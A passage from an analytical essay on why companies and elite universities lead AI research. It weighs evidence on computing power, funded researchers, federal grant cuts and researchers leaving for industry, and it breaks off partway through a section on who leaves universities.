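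The counting method matters most for universities in the middle of the table. When a paper counts fully for any university with at least one author on it, universities ranked 51 to 200 seem to have held steady. When authors split the credit equally, these universities declined too. For example, a paper with nine company authors and one Stanford student counts as one paper for Stanford in the first column and a tenth of a paper in the second. The second column is the better guide to who did the work, assuming that authors contributed equally. The divide among universities looks wider in that column, even though the gains at the top are half as large.

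A more serious problem is that the analysis controls for the size of each conference. Without that control, a growing conference could seem to favour elite universities simply because every group was publishing more there. But AI conferences grew in large part because of deep learning, so the control removes some of the effect that the study is meant to measure. In the main analysis, each extra paper at a conference predicts 0.126 more papers from universities ranked 201 to 300. If an AI conference grows from 500 papers to 1,000, the predicted increase for these universities is therefore 63 papers, ignoring the other terms in the equation. If they publish only 49 more, the estimated effect is −14, even though they are publishing more than before.

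The negative numbers are therefore best read as a loss of share, which still hurts a university that competes for students and grants but is different from leaving the field. The loss is partly arithmetic, since with the size of the conference fixed and credit split among authors, any gain by companies must reduce someone else's share. But this does not explain why elite universities also gained while all four lower bands lost.

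Ahmed and Wahed write that universities ranked 301 to 500 published 25% fewer papers than they otherwise would have. They get this figure by dividing the loss by 22, the group's average number of papers across all 57 conferences and twenty years. AI conferences in the 2010s were much larger than the average conference in the data, so the real percentage is probably smaller.

Researchers also move between subjects. Suppose Stanford professors who used to send ten papers a year to a database conference start sending them to NeurIPS. Stanford's total output wouldn't change, but subtracting the change at the database conference from the change at NeurIPS would give a gain of twenty papers a year. The synthetic control method spreads the comparison over 47 conferences, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge that this could inflate the estimates for companies,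 and reply that companies have generally been publishing less research. That decline makes the rise in AI more striking, but it doesn't rule out a shift from other parts of computer science. Deep learning also spread to some of the non-AI conferences, which could make the estimates too small, and nobody can tell from these data which error is larger.

### Whether GPUs were the reason

AlexNet's victory increased demand for GPUs, but it also led companies to buy AI startups and hire researchers, made large datasets more valuable, and made the field depend on practical skills that are hard to learn from papers. All of these changes favoured rich institutions at about the same time, so the comparison of conferences measures only their combined effect.

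To show that computing power mattered, Ahmed and Wahed looked at the words that each group used in its abstracts at AAAI, a general AI conference, from 2012 to 2018. They scored words by a standard formula:

*score = (word's share of all words in the abstract) × log(number of abstracts ÷ number containing the word)*

A word scores highly if an abstract uses it often and few other abstracts use it. Terms for deep learning scored highest among the large technology companies. "GPU" scored higher for companies and top-50 universities than for universities ranked 301 to 500. Those lower-ranked universities wrote more about computational cost and older methods such as support vector machines. Abstracts from NeurIPS gave similar results.

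A lack of GPUs at lower-ranked universities could explain this, but so could a lack of skill. A department might keep working on support vector machines because its professors trained in them and it couldn't hire anyone who knew deep learning. The frequent mentions of computational cost fit a lack of GPUs better, though theorists also write about computational cost, however many GPUs they have.

The second piece of evidence uses OpenAI's estimates of the computing power behind the best-known model of each year. When this measure rose by one standard deviation after 2012, companies published 29 more papers per AI conference and top-50 universities published 4 more, while universities ranked below 100 published fewer. This is the order the theory predicts. However, the measure has one value per year for all institutions, so anything else that grew during the 2010s could produce the same result.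 The 2019 value is also about 85% of the total for all twenty years, so the estimated effects depend heavily on that year.

Ahmed and Wahed had no figures for how many GPUs each university owned, so they could not check whether universities with more GPUs did better than otherwise similar ones with fewer. They make a good case that the rise of deep learning favoured companies and elite universities. The claim that GPUs were the main reason is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

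### Large models up to 2022

The evidence on models is more direct than the evidence on papers, because training a very large model takes a great deal of computing power. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces a 2023 *Science* article by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* reports the article's finding that companies built 11% of the biggest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI performance, companies also had the leading model, alone or with a university, 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% in 2022.

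Canadian data suggest that many academics wanted more computing power than they could get. According to Brookings, academic demand for GPUs on Canada's national research computing platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only 20% of it. Inflated requests are unlikely to explain a shortage of this size, though applicants may ask for more than they need when they expect to receive a fraction. The earlier figures alone do not show this unmet demand, because they could also mean that academics had lost interest in large models.

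Besiroglu and colleagues studied 650 notable models, focusing on the quarter that used the most computing power for their time. Academic labs built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams of only company researchers built 81%. The gap was widest for models that learn from unlabelled text or images, as language models do. The largest of these from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, a model of proteins. Its developers used supercomputers at Oak Ridge, a US national laboratory, but had less than 1% of the computing power used for the largest company model.

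China was a partial exception. A notable share of the large models built outside companies came from Chinese research organisations, some of which had generous state support. Universities and public institutes seem able to build large models when a government pays for the computing.

To compare ordinary research projects, Besiroglu and colleagues recorded the hardware reported in 2,333 papers at NeurIPS in 2021. Teams with at least one company author had hardware five times as powerful as that of purely academic teams. About 30% of these company teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics, but others had much the same as a typical university group. The figures measure the hardware's peak speed, not how long each team used it. The study also counted academics who worked with a company in the company group, and it relied on published accounts, which often leave out some of the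 GPUs.

Besiroglu and colleagues also counted terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications in the 25 largest areas of machine learning between 2012 and 2021. A 10% rise in such terms was associated with a 1.73% fall in the proportion of papers by purely academic teams. The fall was larger in language processing (2.43%) and language modelling (2.76%).

This correlation may have causes other than the cost of computing. Companies may have entered these areas because they could make money there. Company authors also increased their use of computing terms faster than academics did, by 33% compared with 18%. An area that attracted more companies would therefore contain more computing terms, even if no academics had left it because they lacked GPUs.

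Some academics adapted by studying models that companies had already trained. Google released BERT, a language model, in 2018. The number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT or related models rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, about 3% of that year's papers. Running experiments on a finished model is much cheaper than training one, but the company still decides what to build and whether to release it.

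### Models and spending in 2025 and 2026

Since then, universities have almost disappeared from the lists of notable models. In February 2026, Epoch AI's list included 95 models from 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Companies built 87 of them, including 19 by OpenAI alone. Academics built one, five were joint projects, and two came from other kinds of organisation. Tsinghua University contributed to four models and the University of Illinois to three. Most of these contributions were to joint projects, since academics built only one model on their own.

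The definition of a notable model exaggerates the companies' lead, though not by enough to explain a ratio of 87 to one. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) counts a model as notable if it improves on the best previous results, is highly cited, is historically significant, has more than a million monthly users, or cost more than $1 million to train. Few university groups could meet either of the last two conditions. A model also counts as a collaboration only if at least 30% of its authors come from each side, so a company model with a few academic authors counts as the company's.

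The ratio is less surprising given how much companies spend. According to Brookings, Google spent about $1.5 billion in 2019 on DeepMind, its AI laboratory, roughly what US federal agencies spent on AI in 2021. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in February 2026 that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. In March it reported that AI-related purchases had driven $68 billion of recent additions to Microsoft's physical assets. The $25 million that Harvard may spend on GPUs is less than one two-thousandth of that $68 billion.

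The world's AI chips had the computing power of about 17.1 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to an estimate in Stanford HAI's report. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is more than 1,700 times the computing power of Harvard's Kempner cluster, even if every GPU there were as fast as an H100. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. At that rate, a university that doubled its cluster every year would still fall further behind.

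More efficient training could reduce the disadvantage. Stanford HAI gives the example of Olmo, a family of open-weight models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. One Olmo model has 32 billion parameters, about a ninetieth as many as xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI says the two perform comparably on several benchmarks, and it credits careful selection of Olmo's training data. But on the one benchmark it charts, a mathematics competition for high-school students, Olmo 3 scored 78% and Grok 4 scored 93%. Training even a 32-billion-parameter model is also well beyond the means of most university groups.

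Universities still publish far more AI research than companies do. In Stanford HAI's count, they produced 68% of the 2024 AI publications with known affiliations, and companies produced 11%. These totals combine all universities, so they can't show whether lower-ranked ones lost ground to the elite. The number of company papers among the year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024, but recent citation counts are still changing, and a large computing budget may do little for a paper's citations. Company secrecy may now limit academics as well. Of the 95 notable models from 2025, 80 came without their training code, which makes the results harder for outsiders to reproduce.

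### What a few GPUs can do

A university group can do useful research with less computing power than Google has, depending on what its own GPUs allow. In their 2024 survey, Khandelwal and colleagues found that most academics used GPUs to run, adapt or analyse existing models, or to train small ones. Only 17% were training language or image models from scratch on large datasets, and those models had fewer than a billion parameters. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing at 3 out of 5 or lower. For 41%, the campus cluster could not combine GPUs across machines, which limited them to models that fit on one machine, usually with up to eight GPUs.

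The training times that Khandelwal and colleagues calculated for such equipment depend on careful tuning. For each model and set of GPUs, they tried up to 22 combinations of techniques for saving memory, such as storing different parts of a model on different GPUs. Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, would take 41 days to train on four A100s with standard settings, instead of 18 with the best ones. The original developers had used 64 GPUs for three days, more than twice the GPU time needed with the best settings.

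The table shows the best times for one training run of each Pythia model, in days.

| Parameters | Four A100s | Eight A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 410 million | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 | 77 | 32 |

A patient group with a modest budget can train a model with a billion parameters. In 2024, a machine with four H100s cost $130,000 and could do it in eight days, while a desktop computer with two gaming GPUs cost about $4,000 and would take 108 days. Khandelwal and colleagues also found that buying was much cheaper than renting. Eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years, although the purchase price leaves out electricity and staff.

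These results weaken the claim that most universities can't train language models at all. They are less encouraging for a group that wants its results to apply to current models, because the Pythia models date from 2023 and were trained on relatively little text. OLMo-1B, an early Olmo model of about the same size, was trained on ten times as much, so training it once on four A100s would take roughly half a year.

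Leaving large training runs to a few companies may also affect what the whole field learns. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Researchers first attributed its success largely to the matching task. About three years later, better-controlled experiments showed that the task deserved less credit. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the field had settled on one approach too early, and that research would be more varied if small groups could run such experiments themselves. They offer only one case, and the later experiments also came from a well-resourced lab, Google's, so it is hard to say how often a shortage of GPUs at universities delays a correction.

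## The view that elite universities lead because they can pay for more researchers

A professor with ten junior researchers can run more projects at once than a professor with three. Some researchers believe this is the main reason elite universities publish more. If they are right, a professor who moved from a poor department to a rich one would publish more without becoming more talented.

Most of the evidence comes from two studies by a team at the University of Colorado Boulder. Both rank universities by prestige in faculty hiring, and "elite" here means near the top of that ranking.

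### Where professors train and where they work

Professors at elite universities usually trained at elite universities too, so a simple comparison can't show whether their training or their workplace makes them productive. Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, separated the two effects. They followed 2,453 computer science professors who took a first faculty job between 1970 and 2011 at the 205 departments in the United States and Canada that grant PhDs. They paired professors of the same gender and similar age, with similar postdoctoral experience, in subfields that publish at similar rates.

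In 359 of these pairs, the two professors worked at similarly prestigious universities but had trained at universities of different prestige. The one with the more prestigious PhD did not publish significantly more in the first five years of the job. In another 194 pairs, the two had similar training and had published about equally before becoming professors, but one got a job at a more prestigious university. That person published 5.1 more papers on average over the next five years.

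The professor at the more prestigious university published more in only 57% of the pairs, so much of the average difference must come from pairs in which that professor published far more. For comparison, professors at the top fifth of universities published 17 more papers in their first five years than professors at the bottom fifth.

An elite department could have productive professors because it hires them, pressures everyone to publish, dismisses people who publish little, or makes research easier. Way and colleagues checked the evidence for the first three explanations among 555 professors who did not yet have tenure in 2011.

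- **Hiring.** For every ten places higher that a professor's new university ranked, the professor had published only 0.28 more papers in the five years before getting the job. The middle of the top fifth is 164 places above the middle of the bottom fifth, which would make a difference of fewer than five papers, compared with 17 afterwards.
- **Pressure.** New professors did not generally adjust to their colleagues' habits. Only 39% ended up closer to their department's typical output than to their own earlier output.
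- **Dismissal.** Departments at every level of prestige kept similar proportions of their new professors, about 72% overall. The number of papers someone published was a poor guide to whether they stayed.

Way and colleagues concluded by elimination that the working environment explains most of the gap. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because hiring committees may be able to use letters and talks to spot candidates who are about to publish a lot. Way and colleagues reply that such people would probably have published more already. However, students publish much less than professors do, so a small difference before hiring could reflect a larger difference in ability.

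Salary data give more support to the idea that elite universities select better people. Garro-Marín, Kahn and Lang conclude in *Do Elite Universities Overpay Their Faculty?* that elite institutions pay more because they hire the professors whom universities value most. They also found that professors are as likely to move to a less prestigious university as to a more prestigious one, and get a raise either way. These findings are compatible with those of Way and colleagues, who counted the papers of new professors, because a salary can also reflect the quality of someone's work and a reputation built over decades.

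Way and colleagues compared departments' characteristics with their professors' output to find out which features of elite departments help. Professors published more in larger departments and in those with more PhD students per professor. When prestige was left out of the analysis, they published less in departments with large undergraduate programmes or many administrative staff. Way and colleagues present these correlations as hypotheses to test. Two of the researchers, Larremore and Clauset, later worked with other colleagues to test the hypothesis about junior researchers.

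### Papers written with the group and without it

*Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (Zhang, Wapman and colleagues, 2022) covers 78,802 professors at 262 US universities in 25 disciplines from 2008 to 2017. It links the professors to 1.6 million papers and to a federal survey that counts graduate students and postdocs in each department. It defines funded researchers as all postdocs plus the graduate students on research assistantships, fellowships or traineeships, excluding students who pay their own way or work as teaching assistants.

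Zhang and colleagues divided each professor's papers into two kinds. A group paper has at least one co-author from the same department who is not a professor, such as a student or postdoc. All other papers are individual papers, even if the professor wrote them with colleagues elsewhere. They also separated disciplines where professors normally put their names on papers with their students, such as computer science, engineering and biology, from those where they usually don't, such as economics and mathematics.

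Professors averaged 1.92 papers a year in the disciplines where they publish with their students, compared with 1.05 in the others. They wrote almost the same number of individual papers, 0.74 and 0.78 a year, but 1.18 group papers a year in the first set of disciplines and 0.27 in the second. Nearly all of the extra output therefore came from papers with students and postdocs.

Elite departments have more funded researchers per professor. Their students and postdocs publish hardly any more than those elsewhere, only 0.0075 more papers a year for each tenth of the prestige ranking. Professors with the same number of group papers have worked with about the same number of people, whether their department is in the more or less prestigious half. If each junior researcher produces about as much everywhere, elite professors must publish more group papers because they have more junior researchers.

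### Does labour explain most of the gap?

Zhang and colleagues write that the higher output of elite researchers is "largely explained" by their advantage in labour. Their own figures support a weaker claim. They divided universities into ten prestige groups, or deciles, with roughly equal numbers of professors in each. Every step up added 0.06 group papers and 0.04 individual papers per professor per year. There are nine steps from the bottom decile to the top one, so the gap is:

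*group papers: 9 × 0.06 = 0.54 a year*

*individual papers: 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 a year*

Group papers make up 60% of the gap of 0.90 papers a year. The other 40% is individual papers, written without any student or postdoc from the professor's department, which a larger group can't directly explain. Zhang and colleagues call the rise in individual papers modest, but professors write fewer of these to begin with, so in percentage terms they rise with prestige nearly as fast as group papers do.

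The true share for labour could be higher or lower than 60%. These averages seem to include disciplines where professors rarely publish with students, so group papers may make up more of the gap in computer science. Papers that professors write with former students who have moved to other universities also count as individual papers, not group papers. But some group papers might exist because elite professors have lighter teaching loads, better equipment or better contacts, rather than more students.

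Zhang and colleagues also used regressions to separate the effect of funded researchers from that of prestige. In simplified form, their model is:

*log(expected papers) = β₀ + β₁ × funded researchers + β₂ × prestige + other characteristics*

The measure of funded researchers is the logarithm of the combined number of funded researchers and professors, divided by the number of professors. Each variable is in standard deviations, so a β₁ of 0.15 means that a department one standard deviation above average in funded researchers publishes about 16% more papers per professor (e^0.15 = 1.16), other characteristics being equal.

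They ran a strict version of the model on only the 739 departments that matched a single entry in the federal survey, and a looser version on 1,800. Another version used individual professors and accounted for their rank, gender and years since the PhD. The table shows the results for total papers in disciplines where professors publish with their students.

| Version | Effect of more funded researchers | Effect of more prestige |
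|---|---|---|
| Departments, strict matching | +16% | +6% (not significant) |
| Departments, looser matching | +13% | +15% |
| Individual professors | +6% | +17% |

Funded researchers have a statistically significant effect in every version, which is why Zhang and colleagues describe the result as robust. But that effect is larger than the effect of prestige only in the strict version. Looser matching may measure funded researchers less accurately, which would cause some of their effect to be attributed to prestige, because elite departments have more of both. Even so, it is hard to conclude from this table that prestige matters only because it brings more labour.

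The evidence better supports the claim that labour matters to some extent. In disciplines where professors don't publish with their students, the number of funded researchers did not predict total papers, even though elite departments in those disciplines also have more funded researchers. Where professors do publish with students, having more funded researchers predicted more papers with the professor as last author, the usual place for the head of a group, but not more with the professor as first author. This would be expected if students and postdocs were doing the additional work.

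The remaining effect of prestige could have several causes. *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists* (2022) attributes a large proportion of the advantage at prestigious institutions to researchers' networks of co-authors. This explanation overlaps with the labour explanation, since a professor's students are also co-authors, but it would also cover a Stanford professor's papers with well-connected colleagues at other universities.

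### Professors who change universities

Zhang and colleagues' most direct test used professors who changed universities in mid-career. Of 806 such professors in disciplines with group papers, 52% moved to a department with more funded researchers per professor than their old one, and the rest moved to a department with fewer. Because these two sets of professors differed before they moved, Zhang and colleagues used each person's earlier output, group size, rank, gender and university to estimate how likely they were to move to a department with more funded researchers. They then compared people in the same discipline with similar likelihoods, and dropped 28 who had no good match.

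Among the remaining 778, those who moved to departments with more funded researchers had 0.9 more group members three to four years later than those who moved to departments with fewer. The standard error was 0.4, so the true difference could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 1.7 people.

Groups generally shrank after a move, so the 0.9-person difference doesn't mean that groups grew by that much when they moved to a richer department. Some of it may come from those groups shrinking less. Zhang and colleagues also counted only students and postdocs who had published with the professor in the previous three years. This leaves out students with no papers yet, and a professor who helped the same students publish sooner would seem to have a larger group.

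Professors also choose where to move. A professor who has just won a large grant and plans to hire five people may prefer a department that attracts many students, but that professor's group would have grown anyway. The study has no data on when professors won grants.

Zhang and colleagues also compared 805 professors who had moved up or down in prestige. In the third year after the move, those who had moved up published 0.50 more group papers than those who had moved down. But they also published 0.47 more individual papers, a gap that was not present two years after the move. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this could be noise, or that professors rebuild their groups first and return to their own projects later. It could also mean that elite universities help professors in ways that have little to do with group size.

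### How much of this applies to AI

Computer science has the smallest labour advantage that Zhang and colleagues report for the top decile. The top decile has 13.2% of funded researchers in computer science, compared with 31.6% in biology and an average of 20.2% across disciplines with group papers. An even spread would give each decile 10%, so a top-decile professor has about 1.3 times the average number of funded researchers in computer science and 3.2 times in biology.

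PhD production shows a similar pattern. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (2019) reports that four top-ranked US departments employed 7.9% of the professors in a group of 104 departments and produced 11.5% of the PhDs. That is about 46% more PhDs per professor than average, an advantage much smaller than the imbalance in some laboratory sciences. *Why it pays to join a big research group* (Hiscott, 2022) reports that in the physical sciences, the top tenth of institutions had 4.5 funded researchers per professor and the bottom tenth had 0.5.

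Including teaching assistants would probably narrow the gap in computer science further. Many PhD students do research while being paid to teach, and Zhang and colleagues found that the number of students they did not count as funded researchers varied little with prestige.

The labour explanation is therefore probably weaker for computer science than for science as a whole. If the number of papers rises in proportion to the number of funded researchers, having more of these researchers would lead top-decile professors to publish about a third more than average. Other causes could also contribute, including the GPUs that Ahmed and Wahed emphasise.

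AI could still be more unequal than the rest of computer science. The federal survey doesn't count AI students separately, and the data end in 2017, before universities built most of their large GPU clusters and before AI agents could do some of a junior researcher's work. If people and GPUs are useful mainly together, an extra student also adds more to research output at a university with a large cluster. Neither study measured computing power, so if departments with many students also had many GPUs, some of the apparent effect of labour comes from the equipment.

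### Papers and their quality

A university can publish more papers without contributing more to knowledge. Zhang and colleagues called paper counts a crude measure and did not assess the merit of individual papers. A department that doubles its number of PhD students might produce twice as many good ideas, or it might divide the same ideas among more, shorter papers.

Way and colleagues found that departments with more PhD students per professor published more papers, but the extra papers were not necessarily cited more. Apart from prestige, few characteristics of a department were related to long-term citations. This suggests that labour explains how much research a department produces better than it explains how influential that research is.

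Citations, but not paper counts, also depended on where professors had trained. Among professors at similarly prestigious universities, those with the more prestigious PhD received 301 more citations over five years. They may have learned to choose more important problems, or other researchers may have paid more attention to them because of their supervisors and universities. It isn't possible to tell which from the data. Way and colleagues also did not measure how good the students were, so a professor at Stanford might benefit from stronger students as well as more of them.

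### The money that pays for researchers

Outside grants pay for many researchers, and the Computing Research Association's Taulbee survey shows how unevenly departments receive them. The table shows how many millions of dollars of outside money US computing departments spent on research, according to the 2025 survey.

| Departments | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
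| All (93) | 3.6 | 9.2 | 16.4 | 36.8 |
| R1 universities (79) | 4.7 | 11.4 | 20.8 | 41.9 |
| R2 universities (11) | 1.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| 1–25 professors (25) | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| 26–50 professors (43) | 6.9 | 10.8 | 14.5 | 27.0 |
| 51–75 professors (18) | 13.1 | 20.6 | 33.7 | 49.4 |
| Over 75 professors (7) | 17.6 | 25.4 | 86.6 | n/a |

Much of the gap comes from department size. Dividing each median by the middle of its size band gives about $250,000 per professor in the smallest departments, $285,000 in those with 26 to 50 professors and $330,000 in those with 51 to 75. These estimates are rough, but the modest rise is consistent with the similarly modest labour advantage in computer science.

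Spending varies widely among computer science departments of similar size. Among those with 26 to 50 professors, the 10th percentile spends $3.1 million and the 90th spends almost nine times as much. The median is lower at private universities ($7.2 million) than at public ones ($9.5 million), although the top tenth of private departments spend at least $41 million. The survey figures exclude universities' own money, so they understate what a rich private university can spend.

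Among the 57 departments with data for every year, median spending rose from $6.6 million in 2020 to $10.0 million in 2025, not adjusted for inflation. Spending grew faster at the top in 2025, when the 90th percentile rose by 60% and the median by 16%. Only about six of the departments are above the 90th percentile, so a few very large grants could have caused the 60% rise, and it may not last.

Research spending also varies by state. The Established Program to Stimulate Competitive Research (EPSCoR) supports states that receive little federal research money. The median R1 university in those states spends $8.8 million less on computing research than the median elsewhere, according to Allen and Taufer. That difference would staff 22 labs of eight people at Paula Stephan's 2012 estimate of about $400,000 per lab, though fewer at today's prices. Part of the spending gap may reflect smaller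 departments, since the figures are not per professor.

EPSCoR tries to narrow this gap by sharing the cost of competitive grants, but Allen and Taufer argue that leading a large computing project often requires equipment and administrators that EPSCoR universities are still trying to acquire. These universities find it easier to join other universities' projects, which may leave them with fewer researchers of their own.

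### Fewer federal grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF) made about 8,650 awards in the 2025 fiscal year, the fewest since 1985, according to Grant Witness' *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (2026). The average for the previous four years was about 11,380, according to the university association AAU. Counts differ slightly depending on what they include. Monmouth University, citing NSF's financial report, gives 8,377 new competitive awards from 43,532 proposals. In NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress*, competitive awards include fellowships, equipment and conferences as well as research grants.

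NSF's total spending stayed about the same. Allen and Taufer infer that more of the money is going to fewer, larger projects at the institutions best equipped to pursue them. But a change in accounting explains at least part of the fall in the number of grants. Briefly's *Science*, which summarises the journal's analysis, reports that NSF cut the number of new grants it pays in yearly instalments from 2,600 to 1,100, and paid some existing grants in advance.

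When an agency switches to paying for grants in full up front, it can start fewer new ones for a while, even if the grants are no larger. Suppose an agency has $30 million a year and makes three-year grants that cost $1 million a year each. If it pays in instalments, it can start ten grants every year. If it switches to paying for new grants up front, it still owes $20 million on old ones in the first year. The remaining $10 million covers only three new grants at $3 million each. Two years later, the old grants have ended and the agency can again start ten a year.

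NSF's fellowships for graduate students follow this pattern. According to Grant Witness (2026), NSF awarded 1,500 fellowships in 2025, down from more than 2,000, while the money it committed to each new fellow rose from about $110,000 to $258,000. The amount it paid to universities hardly changed. NIH (2026), the main US funder of medical research, also reported fewer new awards in 2025 despite slightly higher spending, and said advance payment was probably part of the reason.

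Partway through fiscal 2026, NSF had made 2,179 grants, down from 3,744 at the same point a year earlier, according to AAU. If advance payment were the only cause, the number of awards should have started to recover. Grant Witness also mentions interruptions such as a pause in making awards.

Professors had to write about four proposals on average to win an NSF grant when the agency funded 26% of proposals, and they need more than five now that it funds 19%. This probably hurts professors with heavy teaching loads and no staff to help with proposals the most, but the overall figures don't show which universities lost grants.

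When fewer students start, total enrolment takes time to fall. The Computing Research Association reported that doctoral enrolment in computer science rose by 5% to a record in 2025, even though fewer new students started. It also recorded 6.6% fewer assistant professors and 5.4% fewer full professors, so the average professor probably had more students than the year before. That ratio will change as large classes graduate and smaller ones replace them.

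Some elite universities may lose part of their labour advantage. Axios' *Grad school cuts are shrinking Ph.D. enrollment at Duke* (2025) reported that PhD enrolment fell at Duke and its Ivy League peers in autumn 2025, while enrolment was relatively stable at two large public universities nearby, UNC-Chapel Hill and North Carolina State. These figures cover all subjects, and the trend in computing may differ.

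### Whether one grant leads to another

If winning a grant makes the next one easier to win, early differences in funding will grow. Successful applicants tend to win again, but that may be because they are better researchers. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) separates the two explanations by studying a Dutch programme that gives €250,000 to recent PhD graduates.

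The programme ranks applicants by their review scores and funds everyone above a cutoff. Reviewers can't reliably tell applicants just above the cutoff from those just below it, so which of them get the money is close to chance. If the two groups' careers diverge afterwards, the grant is the likely cause. Comparing them this way is called a regression discontinuity design.

Of the applicants just above the cutoff, 26% later won a larger mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those just below it. Over eight years, the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in later funding, not counting the first grant. Ten to 16 years later, 28% of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19% of those who narrowly missed.

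Between a third and a half of the gap, depending on the method of calculation, arose because the narrow losers applied less often for the mid-career grant. Only 40% of them applied, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. Among applicants, about 25% of the losers and 44% of the winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%.

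Winning the €250,000 grant did not measurably increase the winners' publications or citations. This is weak evidence against the view that money for researchers produces output, because the grant pays for about one researcher for a few years, possibly the winner, and the programme covers all academic fields. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports a similar result in the United Kingdom. Winners of early-career medical grants later raised more research money, but their academic output was no different overall, although women who won did gain citations.

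The effect in the Netherlands may be unusually large. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with data from fourteen programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Near the cutoff, 20% of winners and 18% of losers won a later grant, a much smaller gap than the Dutch one. The gap seemed to arise mainly because winners applied again more often, not because reviewers favoured them.

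These studies follow individual applicants, but the feedback loop that Allen and Taufer describe works through universities. A grant to one professor can help pay for administrators and equipment that colleagues use in their own applications, and comparing individual winners and losers would not measure that benefit.

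## The view that companies take the most from universities

A professor who moves to another university usually goes on teaching and publishing, but when a professor leaves for a company, universities as a whole lose a researcher. Some people therefore think that departures to companies matter more than competition among universities, and they can cite famous cases. Geoffrey Hinton sold a start-up from a University of Toronto lab to Google in 2013 and joined the company with two graduate students. Uber hired 40 researchers from a Carnegie Mellon robotics centre within a few months. But these cases don't show how many researchers leave or how much research is lost when they do.

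*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on both. It follows 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021, linking their papers to US Census Bureau data on their employers and earnings. Studies that trace careers through publications alone lose track of people who stop publishing, as many do after joining a company, but payroll records still cover them.

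### Where AI researchers work

Industry employed 48% of AI researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. But the number at universities also grew over the period, roughly tripling from 3,800 to 12,000, while the number elsewhere grew from 3,500 to 22,500.

"Academia" covers anyone whose main job is at a university, including many PhD students and part-time lecturers, and "industry" covers every other employer, including hospitals. Moves from academia to industry explain only part of industry's growth. The share of academic AI researchers who moved in a year rose from 1.4% to 3.4%. This amounted to roughly 4,000 moves over two decades, while the number of industry researchers rose by 19,000. The rest of the increase probably includes people who trained abroad, students whose stipends don't appear in payroll records, and company employees who published a first paper.

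New AI PhDs increasingly go to companies. 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, cites AI Index figures showing that 40.9% went to industry and 41.6% to academia in 2011, compared with 70.7% and 20% by 2022.

The number of new computer science PhDs taking academic jobs has stayed between about 170 and 260 a year since 2000, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The share taking those jobs fell, even though the number did not, because universities trained many more PhDs without hiring many more of them.

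In Akcigit and colleagues' data, industry's share of AI papers rose only slightly, from 27% to 32%, although its share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%.

### Pay

The pay gap has grown most for the highest earners. The table shows annual earnings in 2015 dollars. A researcher at the 99th percentile earns more than 99% of AI researchers in the same sector.

| AI researchers | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
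| Industry, 99th percentile | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |
| Academia, 99th percentile | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Industry, 90th percentile | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| Academia, 90th percentile | $183,500 | $185,700 |

At the 99th percentile, the gap grew fivefold, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. Among scientists in all fields, it grew by 75%. The figures for industry are probably too low because they leave out unexercised stock options and gains on shares.

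Averages are less useful for comparing a professor with a company researcher, because the academic average includes students and part-time lecturers. Academic AI researchers earned an average of $87,000 in 2021, before adjusting for inflation, far less than a typical computer science professor. Their average pay fell by 22% in real terms over the two decades, and Akcigit and colleagues think this was mainly because more of them came from these groups.

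Some recent offers are far larger. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. Even adjusted for inflation, that is more than twenty times the 99th percentile for 2021. But the researcher had co-founded a start-up, and few professors can expect a similar offer.

Companies also attract researchers with computing power. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, wanted the data, computing power and budget needed to research the safety of the most advanced models, according to 爱范儿. Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, worries about losing faculty to AI companies, which attract them with computing power, data and the prospect of shares in a company about to go public, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty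 to AI* (2026). Pay and the computing gap grew during the same years, so it is hard to tell how many people would have stayed if their universities had owned more GPUs.

### Who leaves

Most of those who leave are young. In 2021, 6.6% of academic AI researchers under 40 moved to industry, up from 4.4% in 2010. Among those aged 40 and over, the rate rose from 0.8% to 1.1%. The younger group includes PhD students and postdocs, who have to find another job anyway, so many of these moves are to first jobs after training. About 70% of all who moved were still in industry five years later.

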